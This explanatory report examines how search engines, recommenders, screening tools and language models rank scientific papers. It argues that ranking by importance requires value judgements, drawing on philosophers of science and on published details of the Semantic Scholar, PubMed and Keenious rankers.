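# Value judgements in AI systems that rank research

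## How AI systems sort the research literature

Research-ranking systems are computer programs that order scientific papers for a reader. They include search engines, services that email researchers lists of new papers, software that helps medical reviewers screen thousands of abstracts, and language models that supply references or rate manuscripts. A *language model* is a program, trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next, that people now use to answer questions and write. Most readers start at the top of a list and stop long before the end, so the order strongly affects what scientists read. The order also depends partly on *value judgements*, which are choices between goals or standards that evidence alone cannot settle, because people who care about science disagree about what makes a paper important.

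### More papers than people can read

Machines sort research papers because there are too many for people to sort by hand. The number is growing quickly on arXiv, a free website where physicists, mathematicians, computer scientists and others post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's own counts of submissions, which roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026.

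arXiv responded on October 1, 2026 with a limit on how fast anyone can submit. The blogger telescoper (2026) relayed the starting figure, two papers a month, and pointed out that large collaborations can probably get round it, because the limit binds the person who submits and not the co-authors. In its first month the limit did not stop the rise. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) put October's total at a record 42,152. That is about 1,360 papers a day, and a person who gave each abstract one minute would need more than 22 hours of every day to keep up with this one site.

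AI tools explain some of the growth, though it is unclear how much. Boboris writes that they contribute by speeding up parts of research. telescoper blames AI for most of the growth and for a large amount of boilerplate. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which introduced yearly quotas for each author in June 2026, provides a little evidence about the quality of the weakest papers. One of its editors-in-chief took ten submissions that the editors were about to reject without review and invited their authors to discuss them. Most could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work. Because all ten were already due for rejection, this is little evidence about the typical submission.

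Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, whose committees choose papers by *peer review*, in which independent experts read and judge each paper. AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, received nearly 29,000 papers from more than 75,000 authors for the main track of its 2026 conference. About 23,000 remained after compliance checks, nearly twice as many as the conference had reviewed a year earlier. The organisers enlarged the programme committee to more than 28,000 people. For the 2027 conference, the third-party tracker OpenAccept counted 42,024 full papers and 5,545 acceptances, about 13%, according to the Chinese news report *高分拒，低分录？* (张, 2026).

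Submissions have also jumped in theoretical computer science, a much smaller field. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee of STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, put submissions to the 2025 and 2026 editions at about 800 each. It expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without limits. The public STOC list for 2027 has 1,665 papers, above the expected range even with a cap of five per author. The same document puts submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, at 12,000 for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

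Organisers under this pressure have started to use software for some of the reading. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a pilot at AAAI's 2026 conference, where a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote one review for each of 22,977 papers in under 24 hours. Every paper also had at least two human reviews. In a survey afterwards, about one in seven of the committee members and chairs who answered said that the AI review had changed their evaluation, while more than half said it had not.

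Some reviewers use language models even when the rules forbid it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an experiment at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which had more than 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. The experiment randomly assigned a subset of papers and reviewers to either a policy that banned language models or one that allowed limited help from them. The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or final decisions. But 22.5% of survey respondents under the ban admitted to using a model anyway, so the experiment measures the effect of a rule that many people broke and cannot show how language models affect decisions.

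### The measures a ranking can use

A program that ranks papers can use several numbers already available for the scientific literature. A *citation* is a reference from one paper to another, and a paper's *citation count* is the number of citations it has received. An author's *h-index* is the largest number h for which h of the author's papers have at least h citations each. For example, someone has an h-index of 10 if they have ten papers cited at least ten times each, but not eleven cited at least eleven times each. A *venue* is the journal, conference or website where a paper appears. A journal's *impact factor* for a given year is the average number of citations received that year by the articles it published in the previous two years.

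All of these are *authority signals*, which carry information about a paper's standing but not its content. They are also *proxies*, measurable stand-ins for something people cannot measure directly, such as scientific merit, and they can be poor ones. Neuroscience papers receive far more citations than mathematics papers, largely because there are more neuroscientists and they publish more. A false claim on a basic question can receive many citations from people refuting it. An impact factor is an even worse guide to any single paper, because a few heavily cited articles raise the journal's average. *Nature* had an impact factor of about 38 in 2016, but most of its papers received only ten or twenty citations that year.

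Software can also sort papers by their text. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text so that texts about similar things get similar lists. A program can then find papers about heart attacks for a reader who typed "myocardial infarction", even if the papers contain neither word.

### From the corpus to the reader and back

In most ranking systems, the operator first gathers a corpus, the collection of papers the system covers, and builds an index of it. The index records which papers contain which words, and in newer systems it also holds an embedding of each paper or passage. The corpora are large. For example, arXiv's page *Monthly Submissions* gave a running total of 2,980,812 on March 12, 2026. A paper outside the corpus cannot appear in any result, so the operator's choice of what to include affects the results before any ranking takes place.

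When a query arrives, the system retrieves a *candidate set*, the papers it will then rank. It looks for papers that share words with the query or papers whose embeddings are close to the query's embedding, and many systems do both. The comparison is rather crude because it has to cover the whole corpus quickly. Retrieval also sets an upper limit on *recall*, the share of all relevant papers that a search finds, because later steps cannot recover a paper that retrieval missed.

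A *reranker* then orders the candidates. Because it compares hundreds of papers rather than millions, it can examine each more closely, and it may use the match between query and text, the date, and any kind of authority signal. It is usually a model trained on records of which results people clicked or saved, so that it ranks those papers above the ones people passed over. A click is one more proxy, since people also click on famous names and catchy titles. Outsiders can rarely see which signals a commercial reranker uses, but they can sometimes find out with a *counterfactual audit*, which changes one attribute of a paper, such as its venue, holds the rest fixed, and records whether the ranking changes.

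Readers take the top few results, so a paper's *exposure*, the share of readers' attention it receives because of its position in a ranking, falls quickly further down the list. The drop is sharper when the reader is a language model. If a program passes only the first ten results to a model, the eleventh gets no exposure, however close its score is to the tenth's. A person might have scrolled down to it.

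Some readers cite the papers they find through a ranking system, and the operator can feed their clicks and citations into the next round of ranking. Robert K. Merton described in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) how eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. The *Matthew effect*, named after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about more going to those who already have, now means the tendency of already recognised work to gain further recognition faster than comparable work. A ranking based on clicks and citations can add to this effect with every round.

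### Four kinds of system

Search engines and recommenders are the most familiar systems for sorting the research literature. A search engine finds papers that match a query, while a recommender suggests papers based on its records about a user, such as the papers that person wrote or saved. Google Scholar does both. Google says its ranking considers a paper's full text, venue, author, and how often and how recently other work has cited it, so signals of authority make up a large part of the ranking. The user sees a list of results and can keep going down it.

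A *screening tool* is software that orders or filters retrieved papers so that reviewers read only some of them, a practice also called literature triage. Its main users write systematic reviews, which try to gather all the evidence on one question. Their searches can return thousands of records, of which only a few dozen are relevant. In ASReview, free software from Utrecht University, a reviewer marks a few abstracts as relevant or irrelevant, a model reorders the rest to put those most likely to be relevant first, and the two steps repeat until the reviewer decides to stop. A missed paper can change the answer of a review, whereas a web searcher who misses a good paper may well find another just as useful. Recall, the share of relevant papers found, therefore matters more in screening than the quality of the first ten results.

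Users see less of the process when a language model chooses the references. OpenScholar, built by researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, searches a store of open-access papers, reranks the passages it finds, and writes an answer with in-text citations. A general chatbot can also produce references without searching, from patterns in its training data. Either way, the user gets a finished paragraph and a handful of sources, but usually no list of the papers that were nearly included.

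The remaining systems output an *importance score*, a number or pairwise verdict from a model, meant to express a paper's quality, impact or priority. Verma led a study of what current models do when simply asked for one. The team gave six OpenAI models 137 anonymised manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference, with prompts built from the conference's own instructions to reviewers. Each model wrote three reviews of each manuscript and scored it from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including impact, originality and an overall recommendation. The team repeated this at several settings for reasoning effort or randomness.

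The scores were very generous. Four of the models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini) accepted nearly every paper, and o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two-thirds, while the real conference had accepted fewer than a quarter. For Verma, this raises serious doubts about whether anyone can trust AI with peer review. It seems to be weaker evidence about ranking, because the prompts set no target acceptance rate and a lenient reviewer can still score better papers above worse ones. However, if nearly every paper passes on a five-point scale, many are likely to tie, and something other than the score must decide their order.

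### Relevance and importance

*Relevance* is how well a paper answers a query or fits a reader's topic. *Importance* is how much a paper deserves attention compared with others. Suppose a running coach searches for whether stretching before a run prevents injury. The corpus includes a new trial with 200 runners that tests this question, and a famous review of sports injuries with 5,000 citations and a single paragraph on stretching. The trial is clearly more relevant, but nobody can say which paper is more important without first stating a standard, such as the number of people a finding could help, the rigour of the method, or the influence on later research.

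If the trial also contradicts what most specialists believe, it is *dissenting work*, research whose findings or methods conflict with the dominant view in its field. Ranking by citation count would put the trial far below the review, while ranking by fit to the query would put it first.

Some organisations deliberately keep the two questions apart. Since July 2026, TMLR has been trying out one AI review for each submission, which the editors restrict to soundness, meaning whether the evidence supports the claims. Other venues apply more than one standard even when they use a single score. 张 reports that AAAI's 2027 conference accepted one author's paper with an average reviewer score of 4.8 and rejected another's with 6.8, so the committee must have weighed something that the average left out. A search engine's results page is harder to interpret than either, because it combines relevance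 and importance in one list, and the user cannot tell how much each affected a paper's position.

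## Why a ranking by importance needs a value judgement

Ranking papers by importance means comparing papers that are good in different ways. One paper may have thousands of citations, another a new idea, and a third an answer that doctors urgently need. Whoever builds the ranking must decide how much of one merit makes up for a lack of another. That decision depends on what the ranking is for, so measuring the papers more carefully does not settle it.

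### Three papers and their weights

Suppose everyone agrees on how papers A, B and C score, from 0 to 1, for citations, novelty and practical need. Paper A has 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3, paper B has 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4, and paper C has 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The simplest way to combine the scores is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight for its dimension and adds the results. If citations get a weight of 0.6 and novelty and practical need get 0.2 each, A's total is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.64.

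| Weights (citations, novelty, need) | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.38 | A |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.46 | B |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.66 | C |
| One third each | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 | B |

Any of the papers can rank first, depending on which dimension is weighted heavily. Equal weights, which may look neutral, put B narrowly first. A ranks first if citations have a weight above 0.4, and C ranks first if practical need has a weight above 0.375, assuming the other two dimensions split the remaining weight evenly. Two people who agree on every score could therefore disagree about which paper should rank first.

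The ranking also depends on the choice of scale. An operator can turn a citation count into a score in several ways, such as using its logarithm or the paper's percentile within its field. Doubling every citation score while keeping the weights equal has the same effect as doubling the weight on citations, and it puts A first.

A paper that beats another on every dimension ranks higher under any positive weights. But someone still has to choose the dimensions, and the lower-ranked paper might score better on one that the operator left out, such as rigour.

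In *Scientific value* (1996), the philosopher Lars Bergström used the same weighted sum to compare scientific theories. The sum requires a full list of criteria, a weight for each, and scales on which differences have a consistent meaning. Even a complete list does not determine the weights. For example, Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as standard criteria for a good theory, but this list does not establish whether accuracy counts for more than simplicity. Bergström concluded that in many cases there is no fact of the matter about which of two theories is better.

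One reply is that good scientists weigh such things by trained judgement, as a wine blender does, and need no formula. Bergström accepted this for *evidential* criteria, which are signs of something else that people value, because anyone can check whether past judgements led to it. *Ultimate* criteria make up the goal itself, so there is nothing else to check the judgement against. Agreement among experts is only weak evidence that they are right, because people can come to agree on something that isn't real. Bergström cited experiments from the 1930s in which people in a dark room watched a still spot of light that seemed to move. Each saw a different movement, but their accounts converged once they described it to one another.

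Some sets of weights are still better than others. A hospital looking for treatments has an excellent reason to weight practical need heavily, but that reason comes from the hospital's purpose, and a historian of medicine searching the same papers would not share it.

### Who should choose the weights

Governments face this problem when they pay for research. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, expected science to outgrow what society could afford. His 1963 essay, published for physicists as *Criteria for scientific choice* (Weinberg, 1964), offered a "scale of values" for choosing between fields. His internal criteria, which come from within a field, are whether it is ready for rapid progress and whether its scientists are competent. His external criteria are the field's technological, social and scientific merit. By scientific merit he meant how much the field contributes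 to neighbouring sciences. He gave the external criteria more weight.

Weinberg then graded five fields (long extracts appear in *Criteria for scientific choice I, II*, a reader's notes on the Effective Altruism Forum). He gave molecular biology an A+ for scientific merit. He thought nuclear energy deserved strong support for its usefulness, even if it earned very low marks for the quality of its people and its links to other sciences. High-energy physics had the best people and plenty to do, but he thought its bearing on human welfare and technology was "essentially nil".

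Victor Weisskopf, then director of the high-energy physics laboratory CERN, replied in *Two open letters* (Weisskopf and Weinberg, 1964). He accepted all of Weinberg's external criteria but rejected the low grade Weinberg gave high-energy physics. It may be relevant that Weinberg ran a laboratory known for nuclear reactors and that each man thought well of his own field. In any case, agreeing on the criteria did not lead them to the same ranking.

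D. Allan Bromley, a physicist who advised President George H. W. Bush on science, later proposed something close to the weighted sum. Bromley (2003), in *What Criteria Should Be Used to Establish Funding Priorities?*, suggested scoring research from 1 to 10 on six questions, including its potential for new understanding of the universe and its contribution to security, the economy or quality of life. Adding the scores would give a first set of priorities, which people could refine by agreeing on different weights in advance. Bromley hoped the questions could be answered objectively, but people would still have to agree on the weights, and he knew from experience that such agreement is hard to reach. In 1972 a committee he chaired ranked 69 parts of physics with help from 200 physicists, and it never claimed that the order was a consensus of the field.

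Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wanted to leave such choices to scientists. *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) compares them to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another, each watching for the next piece they can place. He argued that a single director would limit the group to what one person can see. Polanyi also thought that practical benefits were too unpredictable to aim at. In January 1945, a few months before the first atomic bomb exploded, he and Bertrand Russell were asked on the radio for technical uses of relativity and could think of none.

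Polanyi argued against outsiders steering science, but he thought that scientific merit depended on values. He judged it by plausibility, originality and "scientific value", which combined accuracy, importance to the wider theory and the interest of the subject. Plausibility and scientific value favour conformity, while originality rewards dissent. He wrote that accepting the authority of science means accepting all the value judgements scientists use to sift contributions.

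Polanyi relied on thousands of scientists each judging work close to their own. A ranking based on citations might seem to follow him, since it adds up the choices of many scientists, but a search engine that applies one set of weights for all of them looks more like the central director. Polanyi also admitted that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses good unorthodox work, and thought this a risk worth taking to keep out cranks. An operator who marks down implausible papers takes the same risk, whether the papers contain honest dissent or doubt that a company has manufactured.

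The philosopher Philip Kitcher holds that the significance of a truth depends on what people want to know and do, because there are endless truths that nobody has any reason to look for. He calls science *well ordered* when its research agenda matches the one that well-informed representatives of society would reach in an ideal discussion. Larroulet Philippi, in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, objects that this ideal fails to guide action, even if it is treated separately from the means of reaching it. The operator of a search engine would face this problem immediately, because nobody has held the discussion and so it has produced no weights to use in a ranking.

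Helen Longino's *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* explains that no amount of data can single out one theory, so philosophers have appealed to further criteria such as simplicity and generality. Longino doubts that the usual criteria are neutral and has proposed alternatives, such as novelty in place of consistency with accepted theory. Her remedy is criticism within the scientific community, which requires public places for objections, shared standards, people who change their views in response, and roughly equal standing for those who take part. By this test, an operator who publishes debatable ranking weights does better than one who keeps sensible weights secret, because outsiders can object only to weights they can see.

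### The cost of a mistake

Values can also enter through decisions about how much evidence is enough. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that no evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. The claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison should require far more certainty than the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

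The same reasoning applies to how far down a list someone should read. Suppose that reading a paper takes one unit of effort, that missing a paper that matters is as bad as spending L units, and that a given paper matters with probability p. Skipping the paper has an expected loss of p × L, so it is worth reading when p is greater than 1/L. Two readers could use the same probabilities and still stop at different points. A student preparing a talk might set L at 10 and stop when the chance falls below 10%, while a team checking whether a drug damages the heart might set L at 1,000 and keep going down to 0.1%.

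Heather Douglas has developed Rudner's argument into a general case against the value-free ideal, the view that only evidence and reasoning should affect which claims scientists accept. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas traces this ideal to philosophers who wanted to protect science from the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s. Douglas allows values to help decide whether the evidence is sufficient, but not to replace it. Fear of missing a real danger could justify ranking a weakly supported warning highly, but disliking a result would not justify calling it false.

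Defenders of value-free science dispute Rudner's argument. Bruce Wavell objects that Rudner's examples concern medical and social uses of a hypothesis, and show nothing about accepting one purely to advance knowledge. John Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues*, also denies that Rudner established his conclusion. Rudner considered the objection that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and can leave the decision to others. He answered that settling on a probability already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value.

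That answer seems weak, since people can hold a degree of confidence without first accepting a statement about it. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but gives a new argument for his conclusion that applies to scientists who advise governments and must put their findings into a form others can use. Ranking papers for other people is more like giving advice than keeping a laboratory notebook, so her argument is probably more relevant here.

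The view that science is value-free may well be right about evidence and still not apply to rankings by importance. Rudner reported that many of its defenders granted that choosing one problem over another takes a value judgement, but held that this choice comes before science and is not part of its method. Deciding which paper deserves attention first is the same kind of choice, so even a strict defender of value-free science can accept that it involves values.

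### Predicting and choosing

A developer might object that their tool doesn't judge importance, because it only predicts which papers fit a query or which ones other scientists will cite, and predictions are factual. This is the strongest objection, and it is correct about the predictions. If a model forecasts that a paper will get 50 citations within five years, anyone can check the count after five years.

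Deciding to sort papers by a citation forecast is separate from making the forecast. In the example above, a model that predicted citations perfectly would make the citation scores certain, but C would still meet the greatest practical need and B would still be the most novel. Sorting by the forecast alone gives novelty and practical need a weight of zero, which accuracy cannot justify. Citations could serve as an evidential criterion in Bergström's sense, but someone would have to name the goal before anyone could test how well citations predict it. The same holds when developers train a model on later citations and present its output as a judgement of importance.

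The objection is stronger for rankings by relevance. When someone asks a narrow question and the tool sorts papers by how well they answer it, the reader has chosen the goal. For the running coach who wants to know whether stretching prevents injuries, there may be little to dispute about ranking the new trial above the famous review. But many queries are broad, and hundreds of papers may fit "depression treatment" about equally well. If the operator breaks ties by citation count or date, they add a standard of importance to a tool that was supposed to rank only by relevance. The operator must also decide how many irrelevant papers to show readers to avoid missing a relevant one. A relevance tool can therefore leave most of the value judgements to its users, but rarely all of them.

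### Disputes in medicine and mathematics

These disagreements matter because people who know a subject don't usually want the same order. In medicine, one proposed standard is the *burden of disease*, which researchers measure in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science* (Reiss and Kitcher, 2009) defends a "fair-share" principle, by which each disease should get research resources in proportion to the suffering it causes.

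Health research has been far from proportional to the burden of disease. *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research* (Evans and colleagues, 2014) compared the burden of disease in 2004 with the articles published in 2005, and found that the global burden explained none of the distribution of research. Cancers, diabetes and skin diseases had more than their share of papers, and parasitic and respiratory infections had less. *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* (Yegros-Yegros and colleagues, 2020) reports that rich countries bear about 10% of the burden and produce close to 80% of the publications.

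The largest of these comparisons, *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden, and impact of US public funding withdrawal* (Schmallenbach and colleagues, 2025), links 8.6 million publications to two decades of data on disease. It measures the mismatch between research and disease burden with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when every disease has the same share of research as of burden and grows as the shares move apart. The match has improved a lot since 1999. According to Scimex's *The gap between research and burden of disease to widen over the next two decades*, this is because infectious diseases declined in some regions, which moved the burden closer to the existing research, and not because researchers changed what they study. The team's simulations suggest that the gap will widen by a third over the next two decades, and cuts in US funding would probably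 speed this up.

The divergence can be measured, but calling it a fault requires a standard such as fair shares. Weinberg's internal criteria would instead favour a disease on which scientists are ready to make progress over a more harmful one on which they are stuck. *On the unfairness of the fair-share principle for health research* (Wang, 2025) rejects fair shares because burden estimates count the immediate causes of ill health disease by disease, so a budget based on them neglects social conditions and the public health research that studies them. Each of these views could rank a malaria trial, a skin cancer trial and a study of housing in a different order. Ranking by citations would avoid choosing between these views, but it would tend to favour the fields that already have the most papers.

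In mathematics, the dispute is about the purpose of the work. On September 11, 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major open problems, but called solving problems only a "tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, the solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight, which mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. The signatories fear that many hastily announced true-or-false answers will break this link between solutions and insight. In Bergström's terms, they treat a solved problem as an evidential criterion and understanding as the ultimate one.

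The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) also described a mismatch of values. In his view, answers can be useful but are not the goal of academic mathematics. Other mathematicians disagreed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agreed that understanding is what matters, but argued that people's idea of it has always changed and that AI is the next stage in that change. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Lior Pachter (2026) doubted that the mathematical community had been pursuing understanding either, because it has not taken good care of its students and ideas.

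Timothy Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who want above all to solve problems, and value understanding as a means, to those who want above all to understand, and value problems as a means. Gowers thinks it has been good for mathematics to have both, and does not want to call either temperament wrong. If an AI system proves a famous conjecture in 200 barely readable pages, and someone later writes a short paper explaining why it is true, mathematicians at the two ends could reasonably rank the two papers in opposite orders.

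## How academic search engines and paper recommenders order their results

A search engine has to put papers in some order, whether or not scientists agree on what makes a paper important. Most operators publish little about how they do this, partly because competitors could copy them. One exception is the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which in 2020 released the model that ordered results in Semantic Scholar, its free search engine for papers. *Building a Better Search Engine for Semantic Scholar* (Feldman, 2020) is a frank account of the five months it took to build. The system is old now, but few working search engines have disclosed so much of their design.

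### The Semantic Scholar ranker of 2020

When someone typed a query, a program called Elasticsearch searched nearly 190 million papers and returned the best 1,000. A reranker then scored those papers and sorted them by score.

The reranker received 22 numbers, or *features*, for each paper. The team had started with 90 and found most of them useless or harmful. Seventeen of the 22 describe how well the query matches the paper's text, authors, venue or year. One, for example, is the fraction of the query that appears in the title. The venue features only check whether the query names the venue and do not measure its prestige.

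The other five features don't depend on the query. They are whether an abstract is available, the paper's age, its citation count, its citations divided by its age, and its number of "key" citations. Key citations are probably those Semantic Scholar calls "highly influential" on its page *Our Product*, meaning that a model has classified the cited paper as having a significant impact on the citing paper.

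The team trained a model made of many small decision trees on about three years of search logs, rather than setting a weight for each feature by hand. For each past query, training compared pairs of results and adjusted the trees so that, in as many pairs as possible, the paper people had clicked more often got the higher score.

People also click the first result partly because it is first, so the team corrected for position. The chance that a reader clicks a paper is e × a, where e is the probability that they look at its position and a is the probability that they click it once they have looked. Multiplying the weight of each training example by 1/e cancels e and leaves a. If readers always look at the first result but look at the fifth only 20% of the time, a click on the fifth counts five times as much as a click on the first. Ai2 estimated how often readers look at each position by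 randomly swapping results on its live pages.

This correction removes the advantage of a high position but leaves every other reason for clicking, such as a famous author's name. It also does nothing for papers that earlier rankers left off the page. The logs covered only the 10 to 30 results shown for each query, while the new model had to sort 1,000.

### Where citations and recency enter

Feldman stated openly that the team believed both recency and citation count drive a paper's importance. They applied this belief first to the training data. Many clicks looked like noise, so the team kept a search only if the papers people clicked were all more cited than the ones they passed over, all more recent, or all a closer match to the query in the title, the author names or the venue. This rule led the team to discard about a third of the searches.

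In Feldman's example, someone searches for "deep learning" and sees a 1990 paper with 15,000 citations, a 2000 paper with 10,000 and a 2015 paper with 5,000, all equally on topic. If they click the 2000 paper, the filter drops the search because that paper is neither the most cited nor the most recent.

Some cleaning was reasonable. A person who types an exact title and clicks the second result may already have read the first, and a model without access to their history would wrongly learn to rank the second result above the first. But the filter also removes clicks from people who chose a paper for its better method or unusual argument, unless the paper fit one of the five patterns. The loss may be small in practice, because none of the 22 features describes a paper's method or argument, so the model could have learned little from those clicks.

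The standard also limited what the model could learn from the searches that remained. Feldman's team put a *monotonicity constraint* on every feature except the paper's age. This constraint lets the score move in only one direction as a feature rises while the others stay fixed. The post does not give the direction for citations, but it was almost certainly upward, since the team treated citations as a mark of importance. If so, a higher citation count could never lower a paper's score, even if readers had more often clicked the less cited of two equally good matches.

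The model could have learned to favour either older or newer papers, and it learned to favour newer ones. Feldman inferred from this that academic users like recent work. They probably do, but the filter may have exaggerated the preference, because it kept searches where people clicked only the newest papers and had no equivalent rule for searches where they clicked only the oldest.

Citations also helped papers reach the reranker. Tyler Murray, who led search engineering at Semantic Scholar and wrote part of the same post, explained that the team considered highly cited papers more relevant and boosted them during retrieval. In this report's terms, the team was judging importance, although it called this relevance.

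The team's main test used the same standard again. They had first chosen between models by how well each predicted clicks it had not seen, but the best predictor made such bizarre errors that it was unusable. So two people spent two or three days breaking 250 real queries into their parts, such as the two authors, conference, year and two technical phrases named in one query. The team ran each query on several search engines, including Google Scholar, and counted how many of the top results matched every part. If the best engine had three such results, the new model's top three had to match every part too.

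Those top results also had to be sorted from most to least cited, or from newest to oldest. With two results, an order fails only if the first paper is both older and less cited than the second. With five results and no ties, at most two of the 120 possible orders pass. A model that found the right five papers and put the most rigorous first would usually fail.

### What the results measured

The pass rate on the 250 queries was about 0.7 when development began and 0.93 for the final model. The team had tuned the model on these same queries, and Feldman did not know how much the pass rate would change with a different set. The pass rate also partly measures agreement with the team's own standard. Filtering the clicks improved it by 10% to 15%, but the filter and the test both favour citation order and date order, so some of that gain could have appeared even if the filter did not help users.

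The live experiment is better evidence. Over a few weeks, people who got the new ranker clicked about 8% more results per query. Their highest click also moved up the page, and the average reciprocal of its position (1 for the first result, 0.5 for the second) rose by about 9%. Users probably found papers they wanted sooner. Neither figure measures whether those papers were sound, whether they helped the people who read them, or whether good papers with few citations lost readers.

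Semantic Scholar may still use this model. Its undated help page *How are documents ranked?* refers readers to the 2020 release as the complete reranker, and the public code, Ai2's *s2search*, has only two recorded changes. Ai2 does not seem to have published a newer description. According to the help page, users can also choose other orders, including by citation count and by date.

### Signals in other search engines

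PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's free search engine for biomedical papers, has a similar design but relies more directly on popularity. Its ranking, called Best Match, first scores papers with BM25, a standard formula that rewards matching words and gives rare words more weight. A model trained on clicks then reorders the top 500 papers. In *Best Match*, Fiorini, Canese and colleagues (2018) named four signals as the most important: an article's past usage, its date, its text-match score and its type. Past usage reflects popularity among PubMed's users, so the ranking can favour well-known articles without counting citations.

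Unlike Ai2, the PubMed team had not corrected the clicks for position when they published, though they acknowledged the problem and were trying out solutions. An article could therefore get clicks because it was near the top, and those clicks would count as evidence of relevance in training. The team also needed queries that many people had typed, and collected about 46,000 of them, but more than 87% of PubMed queries are unique. The model therefore learned how to order everyone's results from the clicks of people who typed common queries.

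The live test of Best Match ran from March to June 2017 and included about 2.5 million searches with the new ranking. Among people who had chosen to sort by relevance, the share of searches with at least one click in the top 20 rose from 36% under the old formula to 39% under the new one. The figure was 32% for PubMed's default order, which put the newest articles first. The comparison with the default order is weaker, because people who kept the default may have wanted different things from those who changed it.

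PubMed made Best Match the default in 2020. In *Artificial intelligence behind the scenes*, the librarians Kiester and Turp (2022) objected that an article can match a query's words without being useful in a clinic. They argued that a recent systematic review that disproves a trial should rank above the older trial, even if the trial contains the exact search phrase. In some test searches, the top ten results included articles well over ten years old. Medicine has a widely taught hierarchy of evidence that puts systematic reviews above single trials, so PubMed could have used a standard of importance that did not depend on popularity. Best Match does use article type as a signal, but it learns how much weight to give that signal from past clicks.

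The National Library of Medicine (NLM) now says Best Match uses more than 150 signals. Most of them compare the query with the article. NLM warns that Best Match is not designed for comprehensive or systematic searches.

Google Scholar lists its ranking criteria in one sentence but doesn't give their weights. It ranks papers partly by venue and author, whereas the Semantic Scholar ranker used these only to check whether they matched the query.

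Consensus also ranks papers by both their relevance to the query and signs of their standing, such as citations. It is a commercial search engine that answers questions from papers, best known for a meter showing how many support a yes or no answer. There is little independent evidence on how well it works. The AI Search Evidence Wiki lists a study that found high precision, meaning that most results were relevant, for one specialised query about tissue engineering, but broader comparisons do not support treating that as typical.

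Keenious, a Norwegian company, publishes much more about its method. Its search engine covers about 167 million publications and matches queries by both embeddings and keywords. It orders results by that match first, then adjusts the order with several signals:

- The number of citations a paper has received from other papers in the index.
- The *field-weighted citation impact*, which compares a paper's citations with those of papers of the same field, year and type.
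- A small boost for recent papers, which fades with age.
- A boost for venues in Norway's national register of approved publication channels, with more for Level 2, the more prestigious level, than for Level 1.
- A slight preference for journal and conference papers over work without an identifiable venue, and for research and review articles over other types.
- A boost for papers in the language of the query.

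Some of these signals correct for others. According to Keenious, people who search in languages other than English would get mostly English papers without the language boost, because English work dominates citation counts. The field-weighted measure makes mathematics and neuroscience papers comparable, but the ranking also uses the plain citation count, which favours neuroscience. It also uses the Norwegian register, which Norway set up to help distribute research funding. A reader in Brazil who searches for work on tropical diseases therefore gets results ordered partly by Norwegian academics' opinions of the journals.

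Keenious describes each adjustment as modest and says that none overrides relevance. Small adjustments should matter little for a narrow question with one clear answer, but they could decide which ten papers appear first for a broad query with many near-ties. Keenious does not publish the sizes of these adjustments, so outsiders would have to run their own tests to learn how much they affect the results.

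### How recommenders learn which papers are similar

Recommenders often have no query to work from, so their results depend on what counts as similar to the papers a reader already has.

One approach learns similarity from citations. SPECTER, a model that Ai2 released in 2020, trained on groups of three papers: a starting paper P, a paper C that P cites, and a paper N that P does not cite. The model turns each title and abstract into an embedding, and the training penalty is max(0, d(P, C) − d(P, N) + m), where d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a fixed margin. The penalty is zero only when C is closer to P than N is by at least m. Training on many such groups moves the embeddings of papers closer together if scientists tend to cite those papers together.

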